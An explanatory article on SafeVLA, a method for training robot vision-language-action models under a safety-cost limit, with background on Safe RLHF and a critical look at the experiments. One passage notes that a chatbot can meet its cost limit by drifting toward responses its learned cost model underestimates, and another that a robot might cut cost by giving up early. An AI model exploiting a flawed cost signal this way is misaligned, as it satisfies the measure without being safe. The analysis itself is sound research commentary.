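# SafeVLA: training robot vision-language-action models under a safety constraint

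## Constrained reinforcement learning and the group's earlier work

*SafeVLA* (2025) introduces a method for training a robot to do household tasks while keeping its average number of safety violations under a set limit. Borong Zhang, Yuhao Zhang, Jiaming Ji, Yingshan Lei, Juntao Dai (Josef Dai in the preprint), Yuanpei Chen and Yaodong Yang wrote the paper, which comes from PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University. They posted the preprint on 5 March 2025, revised it on 31 May and 6 November, and presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. In simulation, the method reduced safety violations by 83.58% compared with training for task success alone, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. Several of the same people had developed most of the underlying techniques over the previous two years, first for toy robots and then for chatbots.

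### What a robot policy learns from

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a typical VLA. In SPOC, a text encoder turns an instruction such as "find a bed" into vectors. A second network combines those vectors with images from two cameras, one for navigation and one for handling objects. A decoder then uses the last 100 steps to pick the next action from a fixed list.

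SPOC learned all this by imitation, from millions of frames of expert behavior in computer-generated houses. The training loss in imitation learning measures only the mismatch between the network's action and the expert's. If the expert turned right and the network turns left, the error counts the same whether the robot ends up facing a blank wall or knocks a glass off a table. Careful experts will pass on some careful habits, but the robot has few examples to follow once it strays somewhere the experts never went.

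In reinforcement learning, the robot acts in a simulator and earns a reward for finishing its task, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. If task success is the only source of reward, a collision affects the reward only when it stops the robot from finishing. If shoving a chair aside is the quickest way to the bed, training will reinforce the shoving. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a separate safety layer that corrects a VLA's actions at run time, criticizes most existing VLAs for overlooking safety.

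### A limit in place of a penalty

The usual remedy is to record damage separately from success. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state with some probability. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c, a number that the simulator records when the robot breaks a safety rule, and a cost limit b. Two totals then describe any policy:

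J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sums run over the time steps t of an episode. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later steps count slightly less, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The problem is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b.

With several kinds of cost, each can have its own limit, and a policy has to meet all of them. Each limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it.

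Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes one number and has no place for a side condition. Lagrange's method folds the condition into the number with the help of a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − b)

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can drive L down without end by raising λ. If the policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative and any positive λ would push L up, so the opponent picks zero and L is simply the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit, which was the original problem. Written as a loss to minimize, it becomes

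min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(π) + λ · (J_C(π) − b).

In practice nobody solves the inner problem to the end for every policy. Training alternates between improving the policy a little at the current λ and moving λ a little. The slope of the expression in λ is J_C(π) − b, which gives the update rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C(π) − b)),

where α is a step size. With a limit of 25 and α = 0.01, an average cost of 45 adds 0.2 to λ, and an average cost of 15 takes 0.1 off. The multiplier behaves like a price on violations that keeps rising for as long as the policy overspends.

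A simpler method is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, ν points for each unit of cost. Within a single policy update the two methods are the same, because the term λ · b does not depend on the policy. But to choose ν, the designer must decide beforehand how much task reward a collision is worth, in the units of a reward function that has no natural scale, and will find out only after training how many collisions that choice allowed. With a constraint, the designer instead sets b, the tolerable amount of damage, and training adjusts λ to meet it. λ can also change during training, staying high while the robot is still bumping into furniture and falling once it has learned to steer around it. A designer who knew the final λ could probably set ν to that value and get close to the same policy, so the constraint mainly saves the designer from searching for the right penalty by hand,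 which matters when training runs are expensive.

### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

The group first worked with this method on very simple robots. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a suite of simulated environments that extends OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym. Its agents include a point that can turn and move, a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged "ant". They move to targets, press buttons, push boxes or run as fast as they can. Hazard zones on the floor, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins can generate cost.

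In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the robot earns reward at each step for moving closer to the target, plus a bonus on arrival. Level 1 has eight hazard zones that generate cost and one vase that does not. Level 2 has ten of each, and hitting a vase or setting it in motion also generates cost. The reward formula is the same at both levels. A straight line through a hazard zone still earns reward at the fastest rate, and the violation appears only in the separate cost record.

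The group changed how cost is scored. By default, Safety Gym recorded a 1 for a violation and a 0 otherwise. Ji and colleagues objected that this loses information, since the robot gets the same score for nudging a vase as for sending it flying. In Safety-Gymnasium, the cost of a hazard zone grows as the robot nears the zone's center, although the speed-limit tasks still use 0 and 1. Users can also rewrite any object's cost formula, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, so whoever sets up the environment decides what counts as a cost. SafeVLA later returned to yes-or-no scoring.

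The same paper compares 16 algorithms, and its results are less tidy than the derivation above. One of them, PPO-Lag, adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that keeps each policy update small. On the running tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lag had 98% less cost than plain PPO and 45% less reward. It did less well on navigation. On level 1 of the Goal task, with a cost limit of 25, the point robot finished with an average cost of 37.62. The car finished at 9.84, but with less than half of PPO's reward. Ji and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods swing around the limit more than methods that project each new policy back into the permitted set, and that the results depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. For PPO-Lag they set these to 0.001 and 0.035. SafeVLA lists the same two values among its training settings,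 which suggests that nobody retuned them for a much larger model.

The algorithms also needed maintained code. OpenAI had released four of them in 2019, on a version of TensorFlow that later went out of support. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced that code with a library of several dozen algorithms, including PPO-Lag. Borong Zhang was one of the library's three core developers. It puts an adapter between algorithm and environment, so researchers can add a new simulator without rewriting the training code. Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA with OmniSafe and AllenAct, a framework for training agents in simulated rooms.

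### Safe RLHF

In October 2023 the group applied the same method to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was by then the common way to shape a chatbot's behavior. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) identifies a problem with asking for a single preference. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organized answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, and a labeler who must pick one response has to decide on their own which matters more.

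So they had labelers first mark each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement among labelers was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one combined preference. The improvement is modest, and it shows how noisy such judgments are even when the question is clear.

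Two models learn from these labels. For a prompt x, let y_w be the response that people found more helpful and y_l the other. The reward model R minimizes

−log σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response gets a clearly higher score. The cost model C has a similar loss, with y_w now the more harmful response, and two further terms:

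−log σ( C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l) ) − log σ( s_w · C(x, y_w) ) − log σ( s_l · C(x, y_l) )

Here s is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. These terms push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below zero. Rankings alone would show only which of two responses is worse, but a constraint requires a threshold at which harm begins.

Dai and colleagues would have liked to require a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They judged that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for the average cost, plus an adjustable constant that makes the limit stricter or looser. The training loss then combines the two models:

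L = (L_R − λ · L_C) / (1 + λ)

L_R and L_C are the PPO losses for reward and for cost. Each has a minus sign because PPO normally maximizes its objective, so subtracting λ · L_C drives the cost down. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the update from growing as λ increases. Dai and colleagues also updated λ on a logarithmic scale, which keeps it positive without clipping. SafeVLA uses the same combined loss on robot episodes instead of text, but returns to the plain additive rule for updating λ.

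Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early, small chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA, and put it through three rounds of labeling and training. On the team's own test prompts, human labelers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the final model gained about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. When GPT-4 judged instead, the gains were about 245 and 268.

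Not all of that is due to the constraint. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set, which would have helped under most methods. The more informative experiment compares the adaptive λ with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 and above, or of 0.5 and below, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than Safe RLHF's. Dai and colleagues tried nothing between 2 and 5, so a well-chosen fixed weight might have come closer, though finding it would have taken more training runs.

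*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. Later work provides some of the missing theory. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that alternate as Safe RLHF does but need no fitted reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, including those run only to collect feedback.

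*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was the group's next step, extending the method to models that take images as well as text. It again uses separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and adds three grades of severity for unsafe responses. Training was highly unstable at first, so the researchers added a bound on the cost budget to stabilize it. They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The paper appeared in the same month and at the same conference as SafeVLA.

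### Where the cost comes from

The equations for a robot are nearly the same as those for a chatbot, but the cost comes from a different source. In Safe RLHF, the cost is an estimate of human judgment. By the third round, the cost model of Dai and colleagues correctly classified 85.88% of test responses as safe or unsafe. With such an estimate, a chatbot can meet its cost limit partly by shifting toward responses whose cost the model underestimates.

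In SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues replace the learned cost model with written rules for what counts as unsafe. The simulator holds the position of every object, so it can check the rules as the robot moves. This removes the labelers' disagreements and the learned model's errors, and the simulator counts violations of the written rules exactly. But damage that no rule describes adds nothing to the recorded cost, and λ keeps falling as long as the average recorded cost is under the limit.

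## How SafeVLA defines hazards and trains against them

Zhang and colleagues call their procedure the Integrated Safety Approach (ISA), and their result tables list SafeVLA as ISA. They write safety rules (model), put the robot in places where it is likely to break them (elicit), train it under a cost limit (constrain) and test the trained robot (assure). Because training responds only to recorded cost, what the robot can learn about safety depends on the first two stages.

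### The simulated houses

The robot operates in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms from the Allen Institute for AI. SafeVLA uses 150,000 houses generated by a companion program, ProcTHOR, split ten to one between training and testing. The objects come from Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D models. The paper quotes that larger number, but the robot encounters far fewer. In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used only the roughly 40,000 annotated as relevant to a household, and the download for Zhang and colleagues' released code contains about the same number. Some of these are still unusual objects for a home, such as the harpoon at the end of a path in one project video and the pitchfork in another.

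The simulated robot, a Stretch RE-1, has a wheeled base and one arm. Its two color cameras point at right angles to each other, and it has no depth sensor or map. At each step it picks one of 20 actions:

- move the base 20 cm forward or back, or turn it 6° or 30° either way (6 actions)
- move the arm 2 or 10 cm in or out, up or down (8)
- rotate the gripper 10° either way (2)
- pick up, put down, declare a subtask done, or end the episode (4)

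Safety-CHORES takes three tasks from CHORES, the benchmark that Ehsani and colleagues published with SPOC, and adds a cost record. In ObjNav, the robot has to find an object in the house. In PickUp, the object is already in view and the robot has to grasp it. Fetch combines the two. An episode fails if it runs past 600 steps. Zhang and colleagues left out a fourth CHORES task, visiting every room, and made the new benchmark available through Safety-Gymnasium.

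SafeVLA starts from SPOC (Shortest Path Oracle Clone), a policy that imitates path planners with full knowledge of the house's layout, so no human demonstrations were needed. These planners look for the shortest route, which will often pass close to door frames and table corners. Ehsani and colleagues report that SPOC completed 49.9% of episodes across the four CHORES tasks in unfamiliar houses. They attribute most failures to perception, because success at finding objects rose to 85% when they gave the model the target's true location in the image.

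SPOC is also small and contains no large language model. Zhang and colleagues list a decoder with three layers, a width of 512 and eight attention heads, which works out to somewhere over ten million weights, not counting the pretrained image and text encoders. OpenVLA, which is built around a language model, has about seven billion. SafeVLA tests constrained training on a much smaller model than the term "VLA" usually suggests, and how well the method would work on larger models is an open question.

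### Five safety predicates

A safety predicate is a true-or-false rule that marks a step or a sequence of steps as unsafe. The current version of SafeVLA has five, and for most of them the paper gives short pseudocode that covers fewer cases than the written description.

The *corner* predicate covers tight spaces where the robot gets stuck. In one of Zhang and colleagues' videos, a robot looking for a rolling pin wedges itself into a narrow entrance hall and repeatedly hits the furniture without getting out.

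A *blind spot* violation is a collision with something that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see. The simulator keeps a queue of objects that the robot has observed, and marks a step as unsafe if the robot hits an object that is in the queue but not in the current images. For example, a robot might turn beside a bathtub that has left its view and get caught on it. Driving into a cabinet in full view does not count, nor does backing into a chair that the robot has never seen. Avoiding these violations requires memory, which SPOC's decoder provides.

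For a *fragile collection*, the simulator groups movable objects that stand close together, using one threshold for density and another for number. A step is unsafe if an object in such a group changes state while the robot is in contact with it. The pseudocode doesn't check whether the objects can break, so a dense enough pile of cushions would qualify. It is also unclear whether the list of changed objects includes the one the robot was told to pick up. If it does, a clean grasp from a crowded shelf counts as a violation. If it doesn't, the robot can knock over neighboring objects with the one in its gripper without committing a violation, as long as it doesn't touch the neighbors itself.

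*Dangerous equipment* is a fixed list of objects that includes gas canisters, handsaws, grenades and arrows. The written definition forbids any interaction with them, but the pseudocode records a violation only if there is contact and the object's state changes. Brushing against a heavy stove without moving it or switching it on would therefore probably not be recorded.

The most elaborate rule concerns a *critical point*, an object in a precarious position. It needs a way to tell that something is about to fall before it does, and the simulator finds out by pushing it. Suppose a mailbox sits partly over the edge of a rack:

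1. The simulator notes the mailbox's position and gives it a small push of about 0.2 newtons in a random direction.
2. It runs the physics for a set number of frames and measures how far the mailbox has moved.
3. If the distance reaches a threshold, the mailbox goes on a list of unstable objects.
4. The simulator does the same for every other object and then puts everything back.
5. If anything on the list is also among the objects whose state changed, the behavior is unsafe.

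This rule applies even if the robot never touches the object itself. Bumping the rack and bringing the mailbox down counts the same as hitting the mailbox directly, which is sensible because the damage is the same. The test is still rough. A random push can nudge an overhanging knife back onto the table, so the knife passes as stable. A billiard ball lying safely on the floor will roll when pushed and may count as unstable.

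When a predicate is true, the simulator records a cost of 1. The rule for dangerous equipment concerns a single step, so the cost is recorded at that step. The rules for blind spots, fragile collections and critical points describe a sequence of events, and Zhang and colleagues assign the whole cost to the last step. If the robot bumps a table at step 40 and a knife drops at step 43, the cost appears at step 43, and the model has to learn from many such episodes that the bump caused the drop. They chose this over spreading the cost across earlier steps by hand because that could build in the designer's mistaken guesses about causes. They acknowledge that a better scheme might need fewer episodes.

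Cumulative cost (CC) is the total cost for an episode, so it partly measures how long the robot remains in an unsafe situation. A robot that stays jammed against a wall for 50 steps can incur dozens of violations, while one that breaks a vase and drives on may incur only one.

None of the rules depends on the instruction, a limitation Zhang and colleagues also note. Under the printed pseudocode, a robot told to fetch a handsaw would break the dangerous-equipment rule by fetching one.

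The rules run only in the simulator, and the policy never receives their output. It has to learn from two camera images which objects are precarious or dangerous. After training, nothing checks its actions against the rules.

### The two costs of the March version

In the March 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues defined two costs instead of predicates of this kind. The *robot cost* was 1 for any step on which the robot collided with something that could damage its hardware. The *object cost* was 1 if one object had shifted or turned by more than a set amount since the previous step, and 2 if two or more had, so toppling a whole shelf counted the same as toppling two cups.

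The later version reports one cumulative cost under the five predicates. In its main table, this cost equals the sum of the robot and object costs in the March preprint for ObjNav, PickUp and Fetch. On ObjNav, for example, SafeVLA has a robot cost of 1.698 and an object cost of 0.156 in the March preprint, and a cumulative cost of 1.854 in the later version. FLaRe, the baseline trained for task success alone, has costs of 12.021 and 0.335 in the March preprint, and a cumulative cost of 12.356 in the later version.

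This would be a remarkable coincidence if someone had scored the episodes again under new rules, because the two sets of rules disagree about many ordinary events. Hitting a cabinet in plain view can raise the March robot cost but does not break the blind-spot rule, and pushing a lone vase along a table raises the object cost but does not break the rule about collections. Most likely, the main results still come from the March costs, and the five predicates are a later, more detailed description of the same behavior. If so, the headline reduction in cost is mostly a reduction in collisions, since robot cost made up 97% of FLaRe's total on ObjNav.

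### Clipped updates for reward and cost

Zhang and colleagues took their reward from *FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024), in which the robot earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. *FLaRe* also showed how to fine-tune SPOC by reinforcement learning. It found that an imitation-trained policy easily collapses when the new training begins. To prevent this, Hu, Hendrix and colleagues cut the learning rate to about a tenth of the usual value and removed the bonus that PPO normally gives for varied actions. They also separated the policy network from the critic, which estimates how well things will go from the current situation. Training collapsed when they left out any of these measures.

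SafeVLA needs such estimates for cost as well as reward. An action's advantage is the difference between what followed it and what the critic expected. An action can have both a positive reward advantage, A_R, because it brings the robot closer to the mug, and a positive cost advantage, A_C, because it scrapes the robot along the wall.

PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The reward loss is

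L_R = −E[ min( ρ · A_R, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_R ) ],

where "clip" holds ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a helpful action 10% of the time, the loss stops improving once that probability passes 12%, so one lucky episode cannot change the policy very much. The cost loss L_C has the same form with A_C in place of A_R. The two combine as they do in Safe RLHF:

L = (L_R − λ · L_C) / (1 + λ).

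SafeVLA applies the formula to robot movements instead of pieces of text, and it computes the reward advantage from a success flag instead of a learned reward model's score. A robot can incur cost at any of several hundred steps, so the cost signal is much denser than the reward signal, whereas a chatbot's cost model scores a finished response. SafeVLA's additive rule also allows λ to fall to zero, which Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule does not. When λ is zero, cost has no influence on training until the average cost exceeds the limit again.

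SafeVLA clips the reward and cost losses separately and then subtracts the cost loss, so the clip works the wrong way round for cost. In ordinary PPO, the clip stops an update from reducing the probability of a bad action too far at once. Taken literally, SafeVLA's formula doesn't limit how far an update can reduce the probability of a costly action, and it doesn't correct that probability if it has already risen past the upper bound. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for another of the group's code libraries, avoids this by computing A_R − λ · A_C first and using the result as a single advantage. With small updates, the two versions should behave much alike.

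### One update of λ

Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit b at 20% of the cumulative cost at which FLaRe's training had settled for the same task. For ObjNav, the March preprint puts that cost at 12.356, and a fifth of it is 2.47. The example command in Zhang and colleagues' released code sets a slightly lower limit, 2.31964. With that limit, a starting λ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035, a first batch of episodes with an average cost of 12 gives

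λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (12 − 2.32) ≈ 0.34.

The combined loss weights the reward part by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost part by λ/(1 + λ). The update raises the weight on cost from 0.1% to 0.34/1.34, or about 25%. If the average stayed at 12, the second update would raise λ to 0.68 and the third to 1.02, making cost count slightly more than reward.

λ rises much faster than it falls. Average cost can exceed the limit by 10 or more, but it can never be more than 2.32 below it, so even a policy with no violations at all would lower λ by only 0.08 per update. After a bad start, the weight on safety stays high for some time.

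The code may not follow the printed rule exactly. SafePO uses the same starting value and step size but updates λ with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, so the first step is about 0.035 however large the excess. If SafeVLA's code does the same, the first update would raise λ from 0.001 to 0.036, giving cost a weight of 3.5%, and λ would take about ten updates to reach 0.34. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to one of the libraries behind SafeVLA, also lists the optimizer for λ as a setting. It warns that the agent can end up with little reward if λ starts too high or moves too fast, and can violate the constraint if λ is too low.

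The limit depends on how often the baseline violated the safety constraints. FLaRe's policy had an average cost of about 43 on Fetch in the March tests. If its training cost settled near that value, a limit of one fifth of it would allow the robot between eight and nine violations per episode, more than three times as many as on ObjNav. Fetch is harder and its episodes offer more chances to hit something, so the robot may need a looser limit to learn the task. But the limit isn't based on how much damage a household would accept.

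Zhang and colleagues trained on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, for 15 million simulator steps each on ObjNav and PickUp and 25 million on Fetch. Episodes last at most 600 steps, so 15 million steps is at least 25,000 episodes. Running that many on a physical robot would be impractical, especially early in training, when the robot still breaks things.

### One budget for every hazard

In the paper's formal statement of the problem, each kind of cost cᵢ has its own limit bᵢ and its own multiplier λᵢ. The training objective is then

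min over π, max over all λᵢ ≥ 0, of −J_R(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ · (J_Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ).

With this setup, a designer could allow two wall scrapes per episode and almost no contact with dangerous equipment. If the robot kept touching handsaws, the multiplier for dangerous equipment would rise automatically until the robot stopped touching them.

The equations for the actual training are simpler. They add up all the costs and compare the sum with one limit, using one λ. The released training command fits this reading, since the version that Zhang and colleagues published in spring 2025, when there were still two costs, takes a single cost limit.

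Using one multiplier instead of five has practical advantages. OmniSafe states that Lagrangian methods have difficulty handling multiple costs directly. Five multipliers would also require choosing five limits, and some hazards are probably so rare that a batch of episodes would give only a noisy estimate of their average cost.

But pooling changes what the robot learns, because dragging a pitchfork for one step and catching a door frame each add 1 to the total. A policy that averages two pitchfork violations per episode and no others meets the ObjNav limit of 2.32, as does one that averages two bumps against door frames. The limit also favors first removing whichever violations are easiest to avoid without losing reward. If the robot can get under 2.32 by staying farther from furniture, the limit gives it no further incentive to learn to recognize a handsaw.

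## What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested SafeVLA in simulated houses that the robot had not seen in training: 200 for ObjNav, 171 for PickUp and 172 for Fetch. The fairest comparisons are with two policies that started from the same SPOC model and trained for at least as many steps. One is FLaRe, and the other is FLaRe-RS, which adds a fixed penalty for cost. These are the ObjNav results, with cost averaged over episodes:

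| Policy | Success rate | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 43.0% | 13.50 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.36 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75% | 4.75 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.85 |

Training for success alone nearly doubled SPOC's success rate and barely changed its safety cost. The fixed penalty cut the safety cost by more than half but lowered the success rate by seven percentage points. SafeVLA had both the lowest safety cost and the highest success rate.

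PickUp was the easiest task. SafeVLA completed 92.8% of episodes and averaged 0.37 safety violations per episode, compared with about 7 for FLaRe. On Fetch, it completed 63.7% and still averaged about 8 violations, while FLaRe averaged about 43.

### The headline figures

The 83.58% reduction is calculated from the sum of the average costs on the three tasks, which is 62.80 for FLaRe and 10.31 for SafeVLA. Fetch makes up more than two thirds of FLaRe's sum, so the percentage mainly reflects Fetch. The reduction was 85% on ObjNav, about 95% on PickUp and about 81% on Fetch. A plain average of those three would be higher than the reported figure, at 87%.

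The paper gives SafeVLA's cost on Fetch as 8.084 in the main results but as 8.984 in a later table on changed visual conditions. One of them is presumably a typo, but the headline percentage is based on the first number and the later table's averages on the second. With 8.984, the headline percentage would be about 82%. The more important question is whether SafeVLA met the constraint. If the Fetch limit was a fifth of FLaRe's 43, or about 8.6, SafeVLA met it with a cost of 8.084 but narrowly missed it with 8.984.

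The reduction of about 80% matches the limits set for training, each of which was 20% of FLaRe's training cost. When Zhang and colleagues set the ObjNav limit at 50% instead, the robot's cost was 52% below FLaRe's. The size of the reduction was therefore largely a design choice. The experiments showed that training could reach the chosen target without sacrificing task success, and that the lower cost carried over to unfamiliar houses.

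The "+3.85%" for success is a relative gain. Average success over the three tasks rose from 78% to 81%, which is about 16 more completed episodes out of 543. The standard error of the difference is roughly 2.4 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. The paper gives no error bars and no results from repeated training runs, which can differ a good deal in reinforcement learning. It is safer to say that SafeVLA matched FLaRe's success rate than that it improved on it. The gap in cost is far too large to dismiss as chance.

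### Which violations disappeared

A separate breakdown shows the average cost for each of the five safety predicates:

| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Corners and blind spots account for 97% of the difference in safety cost between FLaRe and SafeVLA. By this measure, the robot mostly learned to avoid getting stuck in tight spaces and hitting furniture that had left its view. Corner violations fell by 93% and blind-spot violations by 71%, and blind spots now make up most of the remaining cost. This uneven improvement is expected because training sets a single limit on the combined cost rather than a separate limit for each type of violation.

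The paper claims substantial reductions in every category. This is true compared with SPOC, but SafeVLA did worse than FLaRe on dangerous equipment. The numbers are small, though. SafeVLA's and FLaRe's figures are all multiples of 0.005, which fits 200 test episodes. If so, SafeVLA's 0.065 means 13 violations and FLaRe's 0.020 means four. A single episode in which the robot dragged a pitchfork for nine steps would explain the whole gap. There is therefore little reason to think constrained training made the robot more careless with dangerous equipment than FLaRe did, and no evidence that it made the robot more careful.

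### Which parts of the method matter

During ObjNav training, average cost usually fell below the limit within the first million of 15 million simulator steps and stayed there. Success rose quickly over the same period and slowly afterwards. The multiplier λ took longer to settle because it kept adjusting the balance between cost and success.

Changing the limit had the intended effect. Zhang and colleagues trained separate ObjNav policies with limits of 10%, 20% and 50% of 11.60, the cost at which FLaRe's training had settled:

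| Limit | Cost in testing | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (1.16) | 1.16 | 82.2% |
| 20% (2.32) | 1.85 | 86.5% |
| 50% (5.80) | 5.91 | 86.8% |

At the strictest limit, 10%, the robot matched FLaRe's success rate exactly with less than a tenth of its cost, which is arguably the more impressive result. The success rate was about four points lower than at the 20% limit, though that difference might again be noise. In the March preprint's breakdown, tightening the limit reduced robot cost from 1.70 to 0.96, but object cost rose from 0.16 to 0.20. The stricter limit would therefore not have helped a household that cares more about its belongings than about the robot. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports a cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average across five benchmarks.

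To test whether λ needs to adapt, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. SafeVLA had a higher success rate than any fixed-weight policy that met the cost limit. But each weight is ten times the previous one, which leaves wide gaps between the tested values, as in the group's chatbot experiments. Training again with the penalty fixed at λ's final value would have been more informative.

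In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the same constrained training in simple one-room scenes without the dangerous or precarious arrangements of Safety-CHORES. On ObjNav, the resulting policy had a cost of 5.01 and a success rate of 64.5%, both worse than FLaRe-RS's. They conclude that a robot has to encounter hazards in training to learn to avoid them. That is very plausible, but the experiment removed both the hazards and the multi-room layouts. A robot trained only in single rooms has had no practice with doorways or hallways, and the 22-point drop in success rate suggests that it struggled to get around. Training in full-sized houses without the hazards would have separated the two explanations.

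The method for updating λ seems to matter less. Under SafeVLA's standard rule, λ depends on the accumulated excess over the limit. A PID Lagrangian, borrowed from control engineering, also accounts for the current excess and how fast it is changing, which should reduce overshooting. An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess.

| Rule | ObjNav success / cost | PickUp success / cost | Fetch success / cost |
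|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.08 |
| PID | 85.9% / 1.64 | 86.2% / 2.27 | 63.5% / 8.29 |
| Augmented | 84.9% / 3.33 | 92.8% / 1.65 | 67.3% / 7.99 |

On Fetch, the three rules had nearly the same safety cost. The standard rule did much better on PickUp, and the augmented version exceeded the ObjNav limit of 2.32. No rule was best on all three tasks, and one run each is too few to rank them reliably.

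Zhang and colleagues also applied the training to other starting models, EmbCLIP and Embodied-Codebook, each with two image encoders. On three existing collections of simulated rooms (iTHOR, ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR), cost fell by between 67% and 85%. Success rates on ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR changed by between −2 and +6 points. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on something specific to SPOC. Before the safety training, the same models had costs of 26 to 40 on Safety-CHORES and 5 to 16 on the other collections, so the new benchmark does provoke more violations.

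### Impossible tasks and confusing instructions

The paper's most dramatic result comes from tasks the robot rarely completes. Zhang and colleagues put together a set of episodes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, and all three policies they tested succeeded in fewer than 10% of them. The average cost was 2.20 for SafeVLA, 14.63 for SPOC and 71.68 for FLaRe. On the project page, Zhang and colleagues describe the difference between SafeVLA and FLaRe as "over 32 times safer".

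FLaRe's cumulative cost was nearly five times that of the model it started from. A likely reason is that its training rewarded only success, so it did not discourage the robot from pushing against a door frame as long as some chance of success remained. Each step of pushing adds to the cumulative cost.

It is less clear what SafeVLA does instead. The robot can end an episode at any time, so a policy trained to avoid cost could get a low total here by giving up early. The project page describes SafeVLA as more likely to slow down, try another path or stop when it makes no safe progress. Stopping is often right in that situation, but it is a different skill from searching a cluttered house without hitting anything, and a low total cost could come from either. Giving up can't explain much of the low cost on the ordinary ObjNav test, where the robot finds its object in 86.5% of episodes.

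Smaller changes to the instruction had a similar effect on FLaRe. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, FLaRe's success on ObjNav fell from 82.2% to 57.0% and its cost more than tripled, from 12.36 to 41.48. SafeVLA went from 86.5% to 74.9%, and its cost rose only from 1.85 to 2.51. They tried five further changes on SafeVLA alone:

| Change | Success rate | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|
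| Different sentence structure | 82.9% | 3.96 |
| Garbled text | 29.6% | 2.55 |
| Scrambled order | 19.5% | 1.29 |
| Flipped images | 62.8% | 3.54 |
| Noise added to images | 82.0% | 2.64 |

All of these costs are far below FLaRe's cost with a clear instruction, so altering the instruction doesn't make SafeVLA highly unsafe. But the robot stayed under its cost limit of 2.32 only when the order was scrambled. Rephrasing the sentence raised the cost most, and it is also the change that a household robot would encounter most often.

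### Different colors, places and rules

The visual tests altered the lighting, the colors of walls, floors, ceilings, doors and windows, the materials of objects, or all of these together:

| Condition | ObjNav cost | PickUp cost | Fetch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.854 | 0.372 | 8.984 |
| Colors | 3.095 | 1.816 | 15.337 |
| Lighting | 2.490 | 0.687 | 8.516 |
| Materials | 2.983 | 0.638 | 8.244 |
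| All combined | 3.212 | 0.406 | 12.496 |

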